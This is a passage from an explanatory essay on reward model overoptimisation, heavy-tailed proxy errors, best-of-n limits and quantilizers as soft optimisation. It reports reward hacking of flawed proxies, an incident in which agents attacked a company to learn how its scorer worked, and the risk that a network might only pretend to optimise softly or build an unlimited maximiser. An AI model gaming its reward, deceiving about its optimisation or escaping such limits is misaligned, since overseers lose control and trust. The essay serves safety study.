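Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise too much against a proxy. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. Then they optimised the answers of a GPT-3 language model against each proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

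They used both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d).

Here d is the square root of the divergence in nats, while α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Under the first curve, the gold score rises until d reaches α/(2β), then falls, returning to its starting value at d = α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

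Gao and colleagues think the fall in the true score comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy is the true score plus normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, the true score keeps rising at half the speed of the proxy.

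Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed more optimisation before the true score fell. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using divergence to compare how much different methods optimise, since a model can also change in ways unrelated to the score.

The language models in these experiments are now very old, and the gold model was only a stand-in for human judgement. Gao and colleagues also thought the curves might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy. In the Hugging Face incident, agents attacked a company to learn how their scorer worked, which suggests that such manipulation is now a realistic possibility.

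The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these results, but a simple quadratic in d did about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the pattern.

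### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers who use reinforcement learning often penalise divergence from the original model. This is a weaker safeguard than a quantilizer because divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when one rare outcome becomes far more likely. Best-of-64 sampling can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to at most 64 in a million. Another process with the same 4.6 bits of divergence could raise it to about 27% if it diverged only by making that harm more likely.

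*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the proxy has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the proxy overrates one answer by a million points, and the model's baseline probability of writing it is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If training raises that probability to one in a thousand, the average score rises by 1,000 points but the divergence rises by only about 0.09 bits. The model answers as before the other 99.9% of the time, so it is hardly any more useful. A quantilizer limited to ten bits would keep the answer's probability at or below 2⁻⁹⁰.

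If the errors are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, relaxing the penalty allows true utility to rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications.

### How much selection can a proxy support?

Researchers have recently tried to find the point at which best-of-n selection stops helping. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), three language models answered school mathematics problems while a reward model chose among their answers. The reward model's score rose with n, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. A developer therefore can't use the score alone to decide when to stop, and the paper develops a way to estimate the true result from samples.

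Other researchers change the selection rule. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that best-of-n can worsen the exploitation of a flawed reward model, and describes variants from 2025 that choose less aggressively. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge methods by how often their answers beat the original model's. They propose a variant that, under their assumptions, provably removes this kind of exploitation. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models and adjusts the weight of each, which reduced exploitation in tests on mathematics and questions about images.

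Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

K is the permitted divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the fraction of possible answers that suit a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence cannot raise this limit. Doubling M raises the useful divergence by at most one bit, so ten more bits require about 1,000 times as many comparisons.

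The relationship accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. This gives developers a practical reason to limit optimisation even if they aren't worried about safety. But the theory assumes that the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, so developers can't use it to determine how much optimisation is safe when a few answers would be disastrous.

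### Can we trust the baseline?

The inequality limits harm only relative to the baseline. If 1% of the baseline's actions are harmful, then with seven bits of optimisation the inequality allows every action to be harmful. A low rate of harm is also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that at most one action in a million is harmful, we would need to observe about three million actions without harm, and be able to recognise harm whenever it occurred.

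A language model that imitates people is the obvious baseline for a quantilizer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that we can build a quantilizer by sampling from such a model under suitable conditions, but questions how much safety this adds. People sometimes lie and steal, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. Even a baseline of careful people may be unsafe for an AI, because an action that is harmless when one person takes it may be harmful when thousands of copies of the AI take it at once.

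### Repeated selection

According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the inequality shows one reason. Suppose a plan has ten steps and causes a disaster only if every step goes a particular way, with a baseline probability of 1/4 each time. The baseline probability of disaster is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. A quantilizer that applies two bits at each step picks from the best quarter of its options. If the dangerous option always fills that quarter, disaster is certain, because the ten steps together apply 20 bits even though each applies only two.

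Gillen proposes setting the limit for the whole plan, then choosing each step in light of the earlier ones. A reader of *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* replied that it may rarely be possible to divide a plan into steps in the way this requires. The limit must also cover everything people do with the AI. If a company runs a ten-bit quantilizer 1,024 times and keeps the best result, it may have applied 20 bits in total.

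Even if no combination of steps is dangerous, the risks of the individual steps add up. An AI that makes 1,000 independent decisions, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing serious harm, has a 63% chance of doing so at least once.

### Tasks that need more bits

The inequality applies to success as well as harm. If the baseline completes a task once in a billion attempts, ten bits of optimisation can raise the chance of success to at most about one in a million. A quantilizer is therefore unlikely to complete tasks that its baseline almost never completes.

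Suppose the baseline probability of harm is one in a million and we accept a risk of one in a thousand. We can then allow about ten bits of optimisation, and the AI can be reliable only at tasks that the baseline completes at least once in a thousand attempts. That might be enough for very good work by human standards. Gillen roughly compares a quantilizer that uses the top thousandth of human behaviour to the best person in a thousand. Ten bits probably wouldn't be enough for a scientific discovery that no group of people has come close to making. Better demonstrations would help by making success more common in the baseline, so that the AI needs fewer bits.

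### Keeping the limit in place

An AI with limited optimisation might build another AI without the limit. According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer can avoid this if handing decisions to a maximiser would be bizarre by the standards of its baseline. That works less well for an AI that imitates programmers, because some programmers build optimisers as part of their job. Gillen accepts that a quantilizer may create a maximiser, and suggests also penalising plans that gain much more power than expected. He adds that a network trained to optimise softly might only pretend to do so. How to train a quantilizer at all is still an open problem, according to a comment on a discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation.

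Another reader of Gillen's essay commented that it will always be tempting to raise the limit and let an AI optimise slightly more, and that we may notice the danger only after crossing the threshold. Each extra bit doubles the permitted risk, so ten one-bit increases multiply it by about 1,000. Gillen agreed, though he hoped that calculating the limit instead of choosing it by hand would reduce the temptation.

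That hope seems optimistic when developers compete. If a company stops at 10 bits while a rival allows 20 and wins customers with a more capable product, the company loses business without preventing the harm its rival may cause. An agreement between them would require a way to check how much selection each AI applies. Outsiders can't work that out from the chosen actions alone, because they also need to know the baseline and how many alternatives the company discarded.
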